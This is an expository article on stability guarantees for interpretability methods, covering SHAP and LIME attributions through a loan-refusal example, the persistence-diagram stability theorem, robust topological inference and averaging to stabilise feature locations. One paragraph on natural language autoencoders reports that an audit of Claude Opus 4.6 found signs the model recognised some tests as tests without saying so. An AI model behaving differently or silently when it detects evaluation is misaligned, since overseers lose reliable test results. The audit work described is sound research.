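# Formal stability guarantees for interpretability claims

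## Interpretability claims and the parts of a stability guarantee

Interpretability is the study of what machine-learning models have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers might claim, for example, that a particular input feature drove a decision, that a small group of components carries out a task, or that a direction inside the network corresponds to a concept. Such a claim is stable if a small, specified change to the input, the data, the random seed or the analyst's settings causes at most a small, specified change in the result of the analysis. A formal stability guarantee is a proof that a claim is stable under stated conditions.

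Topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics that summarises the shape of data, has theorems of this type for its summaries. Explanations of machine-learning models often have no such theorem, and some widely used methods produce different results when the analyst runs them again.

People already act on such explanations. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people, in certain circumstances, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an automated decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies this right to a refused loan. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic now concentrates on present-day safety work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). This includes monitoring a model's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way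 to its output) for unwanted behaviour and investigating its causes after an incident.

### Kinds of explanation

The running example is a loan refusal described by Günther and colleagues. The applicant is 32 years old and has a yearly income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. Suppose the bank's model works as follows. It gives 2 points per $1,000 of income and 1 point per $1,000 of balance, and it ignores age. It subtracts 6 points if income is below $60,000 and balance is below $10,000. The bank lends at 110 points or more. This applicant has 100 + 4 − 6 = 98 points, so the bank refuses. The claim under study is "income is the main reason for this refusal".

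An attribution supports a claim like this by giving each input feature an importance score. Gradient saliency computes that score from the derivative of the model's output with respect to the feature. Here the derivatives are 2 for income and 1 for balance, so income ranks higher. In image classification, the same calculation gives one score per pixel, which software usually displays as a heat map.

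LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no derivatives. It creates many perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. If every copy of the applicant has an income below $60,000 and a balance below $10,000, the coefficients are again 2 and 1. If the copies are spread more widely, some don't incur the 6-point penalty, and the linear model attributes part of those 6 points to income and balance.

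SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The analyst picks a reference, switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. Take as reference an applicant with $70,000 of income and a $14,000 balance, who scores 154. If income switches first, the score drops by 40, and the balance then takes off another 16. If the balance switches first, it takes off 10, and income then takes off 46. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives −43 for income and −13 for balance. The two numbers add up to the full gap of 56 points. For d features the general formula is

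φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. LIME and SHAP are both perturbation-based attributions, because they alter or remove features and watch the output.

Other explanations concern the inside of the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or internal features and whose edges show how information flows between them. Its standard example is the induction head circuit in language models. This circuit consists of two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. When a word recurs, the pair finds the earlier occurrence and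 raises the probability of whatever followed it there.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to match each one to a concept, such as "this word starts with S". The encoder maps an activation vector h to a longer vector z, and the decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. The standard training loss is ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero.

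Topological summaries describe a whole cloud of data points, which may be loan records or activations. A persistence diagram is a set of points in the plane, each giving the scales at which a cluster, loop or cavity appears and disappears. To build a Mapper graph, the data is divided into overlapping slices and each slice is clustered. The clusters are the graph's nodes, and edges join clusters that share data points. If the bank's past applicants fell into two well-separated groups, the persistence diagram would contain a point for a cluster that persists over a long range of scales, and a Mapper graph with suitable settings would have two disconnected pieces.

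### The five parts

Every stability guarantee has to specify what changes, how to measure that change, how to measure its effect on the explanation, what the guarantee provides, and which assumptions it needs.

The change may be to the input (a slightly different applicant), the data sample (another year's loan records), the model (retrained with a new random seed) or a setting the analyst chose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between attributions to such settings, which include the distribution of perturbed copies in LIME and the treatment of missing features in SHAP. An analyst can handle a missing feature by using one fixed reference, averaging over a reference population, or averaging over people who share the applicant's known features. The two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent, which income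 and savings are not. Replacing the whole method is a larger change of the same type. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A stability guarantee needs a way to measure the size of the change. For tables of numbers, the usual choice is a p-norm distance, which raises the absolute difference in each feature to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The distance depends on the units, so someone has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as one year of age. Text has no obvious distance, and Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a prompt with paraphrases that keep its meaning.

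The analyst must also choose how to measure the change in the explanation. Two attributions are lists of numbers, so a p-norm works again. For two sparse autoencoders, an analyst can match their features by the angle between directions and report the average similarity. The claim about the loan depends only on which number is larger, so it can remain true even when the numbers change. In the SHAP calculation, income leads by 30 points, so the ranking holds as long as neither number moves by 15 or more. A bound on how far each number can move therefore guarantees the claim if the bound is less than half the lead, and the same bound may not be enough for a claim with a narrow lead.

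The guarantee itself can take several forms:

- A Lipschitz bound limits the change in the explanation to a fixed constant times the change in the input. The stability theorem for persistence diagrams has this form.
- Exact invariance means that the output does not change at all within a stated radius.
- Convergence means that the explanation approaches a definite limit as data accumulate. Results on Mapper graphs are of this type, and without a rate they give no error bound for the data set at hand.
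- A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions and limits how often they occur.

These forms can combine. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves a Lipschitz bound for SHAP that holds with a certain probability. It assumes that, for at least 1 − α of all pairs of inputs no further apart than r, the outputs of the model f differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The allowance α matters for models like the bank's, where two applicants with $4,000 balances and incomes of $59,900 and $60,100 differ by 6.4 points. Six of those points remain however close the two incomes are on either side of the line, so no constant L covers every such pair. But if only one in a hundred pairs of nearby applicants straddles the line, L can be set to the usual slope, which covers the other 99 pairs, and α is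 0.01.

The proof follows the SHAP formula. Each attribution is a weighted average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), with weights that add up to 1. Moving from one input to a nearby one changes each of the two terms in a difference by at most L times the distance, so the difference changes by at most 2L times the distance, and the same bound holds for the weighted average. Combining all d attributions multiplies the bound by the p-th root of d. The explanations therefore differ by at most λ = 2 · d^(1/p) · L times the distance between the inputs, for at least a 1 − β share of nearby pairs. With p = 2, the constant is about 3.5L for three features and 20L for a hundred, so the guarantee weakens as the number of features grows.

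The exception rate β is at least as large as α, and the theorem gives a number for it only in a limiting case. This is because SHAP runs the model on inputs with some features blanked out. Such inputs rarely occur in real data, and the model may be less smooth on them than on ordinary inputs. An analyst can estimate α from data, but a low α does not by itself determine β.

Günther and colleagues propose a different kind of guarantee. Their "explanation card" pairs an explanation with the range of cases in which it stays valid. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, covers applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and hold less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. The model rejects all of them, but would approve any who opened a savings account and brought it up to 100 Deutschmarks.

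| Part | SHAP theorem of Khan and colleagues | Explanation card of Günther and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | The input |
| Size of the change | p-norm distance of at most r | A lower and an upper limit for each feature |
| Effect on the explanation | p-norm distance between attributions | Whether the refusal and the remedy still apply |
| Form | Lipschitz bound with a probability | Exact invariance inside the limits |
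| Assumptions | The model is smooth for most nearby pairs | The bank keeps the same model |

The card needs no smoothness assumption and uses units an applicant can understand. But someone has to work out the limits again for each explanation, while the theorem covers a whole class of models at once.

### One claim under three changes

The claim that income is the main reason for the refusal is exactly invariant to changes in the input as long as income stays below $53,000 and the balance stays below $10,000. For every applicant in that region, the bank's model gives fewer than 110 points and the derivatives stay at exactly 2 and 1, so gradient saliency ranks income first.

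Changing the reference alone can overturn it. Suppose the analyst compares the applicant with a successful one who earns nearly the same ($52,000) and has a $14,000 balance and 118 points. SHAP now gives −4 for income and −16 for balance. The applicant and the model haven't changed, and both calculations are correct, but the main reason is now the balance. The two references correspond to different questions: why the applicant scored below a well-paid customer, and why they scored below a similar earner who got the loan.

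Retraining can also reverse the claim. Suppose that in the bank's records every past applicant had a balance equal to one fifth of income. A model with 2 points per $1,000 of income and 1 per $1,000 of balance then gives those applicants the same scores as a model with 1 point for income and 6 for balance. Both models fit the records equally well, so the random seed may determine which one training produces. Both refuse the applicant, who has 68 points under the alternative weights if the penalty stays in place. But the derivatives under those weights are 1 for income and 6 for balance. A proof of stability under changes of input would hold for each model separately and would not reveal this reversal.

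### Stability and faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is separate from stability. For example, software that printed "income is the main reason" for every applicant and every model would satisfy a Lipschitz bound with constant zero, because its output never changes. Khan and colleagues score explanation methods from 0 to 1 by how often nearby inputs get similar explanations. This software would score 1, even for a model that doesn't use income.

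Conversely, a faithful explanation can be unstable. The two applicants on either side of the $60,000 line earn $59,900 and $60,100, and each has a $4,000 balance. Relative to the original reference applicant, who earns $70,000, SHAP attributes 13 points to the first applicant's balance and 10 points to the second's. This jump is accurate, because the model stops applying a penalty at $60,000. A method that smoothed it away would be more stable but would hide the rule. In some settings, faithfulness and stability provably conflict.

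Testing faithfulness therefore requires different evidence from testing stability. Barez and colleagues list the two as separate dimensions of evaluation. They recommend testing stability by repeating the analysis with new seeds, settings and paraphrases. To test faithfulness, they recommend intervening on the parts of the model that an explanation singles out and checking whether the measured effects rise and fall with the importance scores across many inputs. The software that always gives income as the reason would fail this check because its scores never vary, so they cannot rise and fall with the effects.

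The distinction matters for newer tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to turn activations into text and another to recover the activations from that text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They used the descriptions to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model had recognised some tests as tests without saying so in its output. The training rewards accurate recovery of the activations but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

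## The stability theorem for persistence diagrams

Persistence diagrams have a Lipschitz guarantee with constant one. If no value of the underlying function changes by more than ε, the old diagram can be matched to the new one with no point moving by more than ε. *Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer, 2005) proved this for a wide class of functions, and later work extended it to point clouds.

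### From a function to a diagram

Persistent homology produces the diagram from a real-valued function f on some space, such as the height of a landscape. For each threshold t, the sublevel set of f is the set of points where f is at most t, like the ground under water once a flood has reached height t. As t rises, a new pool appears at each low point, and pools merge at the passes between them. The threshold b at which a pool appears is its birth. When two pools merge, the younger one ends, and the threshold d at which they merge is its death. The diagram plots each pool as the point (b, d), and the difference d − b is the pool's persistence.

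Take a path of five vertices, A to E, with values 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2. An edge enters the sublevel set as soon as both its ends have entered.

| Threshold | Vertex entering | Effect | New point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A component appears | |
| 1 | C | A second component appears | |
| 2 | E | A third component appears | |
| 3 | B | A's and C's components merge, and C's ends | (1, 3) |
| 4 | D | E's component merges with the rest and ends | (2, 4) |

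A's component never merges with an older one, so its point is (0, ∞). The full diagram is (0, ∞), (1, 3) and (2, 4). A variant called extended persistence would give A's component a finite death value.

Unlike a path, a cloud of data points can have loops. The usual function for a cloud is the distance to the nearest data point, and its sublevel set at r is the union of discs of radius r around the data. *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (Fasy, Lecci and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with 30 points drawn from a circle of radius 2. At r = 0 there are 30 components, and by r = 0.5 only two are left. At r = 0.8 the ring closes, which leaves one component and creates a loop. The loop disappears at r = 2, when the discs cover the middle, so its point in the persistence diagram is (0.8, 2).

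The general definition uses homology, which assigns a vector space to each sublevel set. The dimension of that space is the number of components, loops or enclosed cavities, depending on which feature the analyst chooses. The sublevel set at x lies inside the sublevel set at any higher threshold y, and this inclusion gives a linear map between their vector spaces. The rank of the map is the number of independent features at x that still exist at y, which equals the number of diagram points with birth at most x and death after y. The ranks for all pairs of thresholds determine the diagram. On the path, the map from threshold 2 to threshold 3 has rank two, corresponding to the points (0, ∞) and (2, 4).

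### The bottleneck distance and the theorem

To compare two diagrams, match their points. The cost of a matched pair is the change in birth or the change in death, whichever is larger. A point without a partner can go to the diagonal, the line where birth equals death, because a feature with zero persistence is no feature at all. For a point (b, d) this costs (d − b)/2. The cost of the whole matching is the cost of its most expensive pair, and the bottleneck distance is the lowest cost over all matchings:

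d_B(D, D′) = inf_γ sup_p ‖p − γ(p)‖∞.

Here γ runs over the one-to-one matchings between D and D′, p runs over the points of D, and both diagrams include every diagonal point as often as needed. The theorem is

d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ ‖f − g‖∞,

where the right-hand side is the largest difference between f and g at any one place. Both functions must be continuous and live on the same space, which must be one that finitely many triangles (or their counterparts in other dimensions) can build. They must also be "tame": the homology changes at only finitely many thresholds and is finite-dimensional at each.

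If the five values on the path change by at most 0.5, to 0.3, 2.5, 1.4, 4.5 and 1.6, the new diagram is (0.3, ∞), (1.4, 2.5) and (1.6, 4.5). We can match (1, 3) with (1.4, 2.5) and (2, 4) with (1.6, 4.5). The points in each of these pairs are 0.5 apart, and the two infinite points are 0.3 apart. No other matching has a smaller maximum distance, so the diagrams are exactly 0.5 apart, the most that the theorem allows.

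A point with persistence p survives every perturbation smaller than p/2, because a perturbation that small cannot move it to the diagonal. Both finite points on the path have persistence 2, so removing one takes a change of at least 1. Raising C from 1 to 2 and lowering B from 3 to 2 is enough. On a path with far more vertices, noise of 0.5 could create many small dips, but each would have persistence of at most 1. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues argue that a feature's importance can be measured by how much change it takes to eliminate it.

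### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts from an inclusion. Let ε be the largest difference between f and g. Wherever f is at most x, g is at most x + ε, so the sublevel set of f at x lies inside the sublevel set of g at x + ε. The same is true with f and g exchanged.

Suppose f has a loop that lasts from height b to height d, with d − b greater than 2ε. One inclusion maps the loop from f at height b into g at height b + ε. We can then follow it up through g to just below d − ε, where the other inclusion maps it back into f just below d. The result is the same as following the loop through f alone, and the loop still exists in f at that height. It therefore cannot have vanished in g along the way, so g has a loop at every height from b + ε to just below d − ε.

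Mathematicians call this system of maps back and forth an ε-interleaving. *The structure and stability of persistence modules* (2012) proves that the smallest ε allowing an interleaving equals the bottleneck distance, provided that the map between any two different thresholds has finite rank.

The loop argument alone does not give a one-to-one matching, since two nearby points of D(f) might both correspond to the same point of D(g). To fix this, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues prove that any box in the plane contains at least as many points of D(g) as the same box, shrunk by ε on every side, contains points of D(f). If f and g are close enough compared with the gaps between the points of D(f), this count gives a one-to-one matching. For functions that are further apart, they move from f to g along the straight line (1 − λ)f + λg, in steps short enough for the counting argument to apply. The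 lengths of the steps add up to ‖f − g‖∞. They then extend the result to continuous functions by approximating them with piecewise linear ones.

Skraba and Turner (2021) give a shorter proof in *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, for spaces built from finitely many vertices, edges, triangles and so on. The standard algorithm pairs the piece that starts each feature with the piece that ends it, and the pairing depends only on the order in which the pieces enter. While that order is fixed, births and deaths are the values of f at fixed pieces, so they cannot change faster than f does. Two pieces can swap places only when their values are equal, and at that moment both orders give the same diagram.

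In the path example, as A rises from 0 to 0.7 and C falls from 1 to 0.3, both at a steady rate, the two values meet at 0.5. Until then, C has the younger component, and its point moves from (1, 3) to (0.5, 3). After that, A has the younger component, and the point moves to (0.7, 3). The point travels 0.7 in total, the size of the perturbation, and ends 0.3 from where it began. But the vertex where the component starts jumps from C to A, and the theorem does not limit such jumps.

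### The version for point clouds

Data often come as a table of distances between records. The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale *a* joins every pair of records whose distance is at most *a*, and fills in a triangle, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, when all its corners are joined. Letting *a* grow gives a persistence diagram.

Two clouds X and Y may have different sizes and lie in different spaces. To compare them, link every point of X to at least one point of Y, and every point of Y to at least one point of X. The distortion of such a correspondence is the largest difference between a distance in X and the corresponding distance in Y. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance d_GH is half of the smallest possible distortion. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove that

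d_B(D(Rips X), D(Rips Y)) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y)

for all finite clouds and for many infinite ones. If a correspondence has distortion ε, points within a of each other in X have partners within a + ε of each other in Y. Every piece of X's complex at scale a therefore has a counterpart in Y's complex at scale a + ε, and the reverse also holds, which gives an interleaving.

The factor of two cancels the half in the definition and cannot be made smaller. *Course 8*, a lecture on geometry and neural networks (Goubault and Putot, 2026), compares three points at pairwise distances 1, 1 and 1 with three points at pairwise distances 1, 2 and 2. The smallest distortion between them is 1. In the Vietoris–Rips diagrams, the components of the equilateral triangle merge at scales 1 and 1, and those of the other triangle at 1 and 2, so the diagrams are 1 apart, the most the inequality allows. The lecture also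 uses the diagrams to get a lower bound on the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is very hard to compute.

The proof never uses the triangle inequality, so Chazal and colleagues can extend the result to any symmetric measure of dissimilarity in which nothing is further from itself than from something else. That covers the angle-based measures that analysts use on neural activations. An analyst could run the same inputs through two trained models, even ones with different numbers of neurons, and match each input's activations in one model to its activations in the other. The diagrams then differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries in the two tables of distances. After retraining, that difference could be large, and the bound would be of little use.

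Some similar constructions have no such guarantee. The witness complex saves computation by using only selected "landmark" points as vertices, and joins landmarks when some data point is close to them compared with the other landmarks. Chazal and colleagues give a counterexample on the real line, with data points at 0 and 1. If the landmarks are also 0 and 1, the complex is connected at every scale from zero up. Adding landmarks at −0.01 and 1.01 moves the landmark set by only 0.01 in Hausdorff distance (the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other), but the two ends then stay separate from scale 0.01 almost to 0.99.

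### A single outlier

The Hausdorff distance between two sets also limits how much their growing-disc diagrams can differ, because the sets' distance functions differ by at most that distance and the theorem applies the same bound to the diagrams. The sampled circle comes close to this limit. Its ring closes at r = 0.8, so the widest gap between neighbouring points is 1.6, and the middle of the missing arc is about 0.82 from the nearest data point. That is the Hausdorff distance between the sample and the full circle. The loop is at (0, 2) in the full circle's diagram and at (0.8, 2) in the sample's, a difference of 0.8.

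Adding one point 10 units outside the circle raises the Hausdorff distance from the sample to the circle to 10. The diagram gains a component that lasts from r = 0 to about r = 5, when the outlier's disc meets the others. Sampling another million points on the circle would not shorten its lifetime. An outlier at the centre would make the loop end at about r = 1 instead of 2.

Neither case contradicts the theorem, because one distant point makes the Hausdorff distance large even when it is a tiny fraction of the data. But real data sets often contain a few bad records. *Robust Topological Inference* (2014) says the ordinary distance function "becomes useless" when there is noise or outliers.

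The remedy there is the distance to a measure. It replaces the distance to the nearest data point with an average over the nearest k points, where k is a fixed share m of the n data points:

d_m(x) = √[ (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x − X₍ⱼ₎‖² ],

with X₍ⱼ₎ the j-th nearest data point to x and j running from 1 to k. Suppose k is 100. At the outlier, the ordinary distance function is 0. The new function is about 9.95, because 99 of the 100 nearest points are on the circle, about 10 units away. From there the function only falls on the way to the circle, so the outlier never forms a component of its own.

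In general, the distance to a measure changes by at most W₂/√m, where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, the root-mean-square distance that the data's mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Moving one point out of n by a distance D gives W₂ = D/√n, so the diagram changes by at most D/√k, where k = mn. With D = 10, the limit is 1 for k = 100 and 0.1 for k = 10,000. If m stays fixed, the influence of a single outlier shrinks as the sample grows.

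This protection makes the sublevel sets harder to represent on a computer, a problem that *Efficient and Robust Persistent Homology for Measures* (2013) addresses with sparser approximations. The analyst also has to choose m, and averaging can suppress a small, real group as well as bad records. If 40 of a bank's applicants formed a tight cluster far from everyone else, setting k to 100 would erase that cluster along with the outliers.

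Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers*, split the data into blocks, compute the distance function for each block, and take the median at every location. A few outliers can corrupt only a few blocks, so the median stays close to the values from clean blocks. The resulting persistence diagram still converges to the right one, at a rate that depends on the fraction of outliers.

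### Confidence sets

An analyst usually wants to know which features belong to the unknown shape M from which the data come and which arise by chance in sampling. Fasy and colleagues use the stability theorem to tell them apart. The error in the diagram is at most the Hausdorff distance between the sample and M. If that distance is below c with 95% probability, then the true diagram is within bottleneck distance c of the observed one with at least 95% probability.

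To apply the result, the analyst draws a square of side 2c centered on each point of the diagram. If the square touches the diagonal, the feature could have zero persistence in the true diagram, so the analyst treats it as noise. A feature counts as significant when its persistence exceeds 2c. If c were 0.5, the loop at (0.8, 2) would be significant, because its persistence is 1.2. A feature that fails the test is not necessarily false, and Fasy and colleagues note that points near the diagonal may represent interesting structure.

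They propose several ways to find c. In subsampling, the analyst draws many small subsamples, measures the Hausdorff distance from each to the full sample, finds the value that only 5% of them exceed, and doubles it. A second method, concentration of measure, uses the inequality

P(H > t) ≤ [2^(d+1) / (ρtᵈ)] · exp(−nρtᵈ/2),

which holds for small t. H is the Hausdorff distance between sample and shape, d is the dimension of the shape, and ρ measures how densely the data cover its thinnest region. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives c. Because n appears together with tᵈ, halving c takes roughly 2ᵈ times as much data. That is four times as much for a surface and about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions.

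Another method replaces the distance function with an estimate of the data's density, made by placing a smooth bump on every point. It then tracks the regions where the estimated density is above a threshold as the threshold falls. The stability theorem applies to the density function in the same way, and the bootstrap (resampling the data with replacement) is used to compute c. The method estimates the diagram of a smoothed density, which may lack fine details of M.

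Fasy and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic data at the 95% level:

| Data | Subsampling | Concentration | Density with bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 500 points | Loop found | Loop found | Loop found |
| Circle with a sparse stretch, 1,000 points | Loop found | Loop missed | Loop missed |
| Two joined circles, 1,000 points | Both loops found | One loop found | One loop found |
| Circle with a few outliers | Loop missed | Loop missed | Little affected |

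No method was best in every case. Subsampling worked well only when there were no outliers. The density method handled outliers but failed to detect the loop when part of the circle was thinly sampled.

The guarantees for the distance-based methods also require more assumptions than the stability theorem does. The data must be independent draws lying exactly on a smooth closed shape of known dimension, with no region where the density falls to zero. An analyst applying these methods to a cloud of activations would have to justify each assumption. Even when the assumptions hold, confidence sets built from stability are often too wide, according to *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017). The paper describes the bottleneck bootstrap as an alternative that is valid for density estimates.

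### What the guarantee covers and what the diagram omits

The stability theorem itself assumes no noise model, so the same bound holds if errors are correlated, biased or chosen by an adversary. The constant is one regardless of the number of data points or dimensions. The SHAP bound of Khan and colleagues, by comparison, weakens as features are added and allows exceptions.

Some interpretability methods now build on this theory. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) follows the shape of a data set through the layers of a simple neural network. The analyst has to cover each layer's activations with overlapping sets, and Paluzo-Hidalgo proves that the resulting summaries are stable when the choice of sets changes. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on graphs such as molecules to score each edge by importance and pick out the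 subgraph that explains a prediction. Its training objective uses the bottleneck distance to make the topology of that subgraph differ from that of the rest of the graph. Small changes in the edge scores then cause small changes in the diagrams, but the stability theorem does not limit how much the scores themselves would change if the network were retrained.

The diagram is stable partly because it leaves out information, though stability does not require it to leave out which components merge with each other. Consider two paths with values 0, 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1, 4, 0, 3, 2. Both have the diagram (0, ∞), (1, 4) and (2, 3), but the component that appears at 2 merges with the component from 1 on the first path and with the component from 0 on the second. A merge tree, which records how components join, keeps this difference. Morozov, Beketayev and Weber prove in *Interleaving Distance between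 Merge Trees* that merge trees are also stable, under a distance that is never smaller than the bottleneck distance.

A persistence diagram leaves out information that an analyst may need to support a claim. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues point out that the diagram of a shape's distance function does not determine the shape, and that two shapes with similar diagrams may look quite different. If a diagram showed two groups among the bank's past applicants, it would not show who is in each group or whether income separates them, so it could not support the claim that income was the main reason for a refusal.

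In *TopoFisher*, Biagetti, Carrière and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of information in a cosmology problem. They inferred physical parameters from simulated maps of how gravity bends light, and scored each summary of the maps by the logarithm of its Fisher information, which is higher when the summary allows more precise estimates. A summary built on persistence diagrams scored about 21, and an unconstrained neural network scored 22.4. On maps from a different simulator, the diagram-based summary fell to 19.24 and the neural network to 8.9. The stability theorem does not predict this result, since changing the simulator is not a small perturbation of any single map.

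## Stable diagrams with unstable locations

The stability theorem limits how far the points of a persistence diagram can move, but not how far the corresponding features can move within the data. After a tiny change in the measurements, a long-lived component can keep its lifetime but start in a completely different part of the data. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner (2015), in *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations*, call this the "fundamental conundrum of topological data analysis". It matters because people who find a long-lived feature usually want to know which part of the data is responsible for it.

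### A path with three vertices

A path has three vertices, A, B and C, with values 0, 3 and 0.1. One component starts at A and never merges with an older one. Another starts at C and ends at 3, when B connects the two. The diagram consists of the points (0, ∞) and (0.1, 3). If the values are 0.1, 3 and 0 instead, the diagram is the same, but the longest-lived component starts at C.

No value changed by more than 0.1, yet the location moved the whole length of the path. It would move just as far if the end values were 0 and 0.001. No Lipschitz bound can hold for the location, because arbitrarily small changes in the values can cause the same jump.

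The longest-lived component still starts at A if every value changes by less than 0.05, because A then stays below C. *Rigidity of terminal simplices in persistent homology* (2022) applies similar reasoning to the piece of the data that ends a feature. That piece stays the same under any change smaller than half the smallest gap between two function values, because such a change does not alter the order of entry. But the smallest gap shrinks quickly in large data sets. If 100,000 vertices have values spread over 100 units, it is at most about 0.001.

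Many explanations are claims about location. A heat map shows which pixels mattered, and an analyst who finds a long-lived cluster in a model's activations will want to say which prompts produced it. The stability theorem gives a guarantee for the cluster's lifetime but none for the claim about the prompts.

### Averaging over noise

Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner repair this by turning the location into a number and averaging it. For the path, let h be 1 if the longest-lived component starts at A and 0 otherwise. This function jumps when the values at A and C cross. Now add independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation α to each value and take the expected result:

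g(a) = E[h(a + ε)].

The new function g is the convolution of h with a Gaussian kernel. It gives the share of noisy copies in which the component starts at A, and it changes gradually as the values change.

To see how gradually, compare two inputs u and v at a straight-line distance t from each other. Both g(u) and g(v) are weighted averages of h, with weights given by Gaussian bumps centred on u and v. If h always lies between −M and M, then g(u) and g(v) differ by at most M times the volume between the two bumps. Only the direction from u to v matters, so that volume equals the area between two ordinary bell curves whose centres are t apart:

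4 ∫₀^(t/2) [1/(α√(2π))] exp(−x²/2α²) dx ≤ 2t/(α√(2π)).

The inequality holds because the curve is never higher than 1/(α√(2π)) and the interval has length t/2. Therefore

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ [2M/(α√(2π))] · ‖u − v‖.

Halving the noise doubles the constant, because a bell curve half as wide is twice as high. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner show that no smaller constant works for every h. For a function with values 0 and 1, subtracting ½ leaves all differences unchanged and makes M equal to ½, so the constant is about 0.4/α.

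| Noise α | g at (0, 3, 0.1) | g at (0.1, 3, 0) | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.8 |

The two inputs are 0.14 apart in straight-line distance. At α = 0.1 the bound allows a difference of 0.56, and the actual difference is 0.52. With little noise, g still shows clearly where the component starts but changes almost as abruptly as h. With a lot of noise, g is very stable but hardly distinguishes the two ends.

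Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner suggest choosing α large enough to give the smoothness the analyst wants, and at least as large as the estimated noise in the data. Getting a Lipschitz constant of 1 here would require an α of about 0.4, and g at the first input would then be only 0.57.

In practice, the analyst can estimate the integral by adding random noise to the input, repeating the computation, and averaging the results over many runs. The paper proves that this average converges to g but gives no rate. For a yes-or-no function, the rate follows from ordinary sampling theory, and the standard error is at most 0.016 with 1,000 runs.

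The same method can track a feature's lifetime at a particular vertex. One experiment uses a path of seven vertices with values 10, 11, 12.5, 13, 9.9, 20 and 1. The component that starts at the fifth vertex lasts from 9.9 to 20, a lifetime of 10.1, and the one that starts at the first vertex lasts from 10 to 13, a lifetime of 3. If the values 9.9 and 10 were swapped, the component starting at the first vertex would be the one that lasts until 20. At α = 0.1, the average lifetime is about 8.4 at the fifth vertex and 4.7 at the first.

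By contrast, the component at the seventh vertex has a lifetime of 19 (under extended persistence, which ends it at the highest value), and its average stays close to 19 at every noise level in the experiment. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner propose using the gap between the original lifetime and the average to judge how confidently a feature can be placed at a vertex. A large gap suggests sharing the location among several vertices, here the fifth and the first.

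### The brain-artery case

In *Persistent homology analysis of brain artery trees* (2014), Bendich, Marron and colleagues studied the arteries of 98 people without known disease. An algorithm had reconstructed each person's arteries from magnetic resonance images as a tree with about 100,000 vertices. The researchers used height as the function, so components appear and merge as a horizontal plane rises through the brain. They sorted the components' lifetimes, also called bars, from longest to shortest.

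The two longest bars had a correlation of only 0.26 with age, while a summary of the 100 longest reached 0.53. The length of the 28th longest bar alone predicted age almost as well as the best predictor they found. They searched many combinations of bars without correcting for multiple comparisons, and describe the results as a demonstration of the method, not as conclusive findings about anatomy.

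A biologist would ask where in the brain the 28th longest bar comes from. For the first subject, Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner found the vertex where that component starts and drew a ball around it. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate of every vertex, recomputed the bars, and checked whether the 28th longest still started inside the ball. The stabilised value, which is the fraction of the 1,000 repetitions in which it did, was 0.471.

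In this person, under noise of this size, the component started near its original location in slightly less than half of the runs. The result was similar for a wide range of ball sizes, so it was not due to the ball being slightly too small. The distances from the original location show one main alternative elsewhere in the tree, which a report naming only the original vertex would have hidden.

Such a jump could occur because the component starts at a different low point, as on the three-vertex path, or because two bars of similar length exchange ranks, so that a different component has the 28th longest bar. The length of the 28th longest bar is stable in both cases. The figure of 0.471 alone does not distinguish between them.

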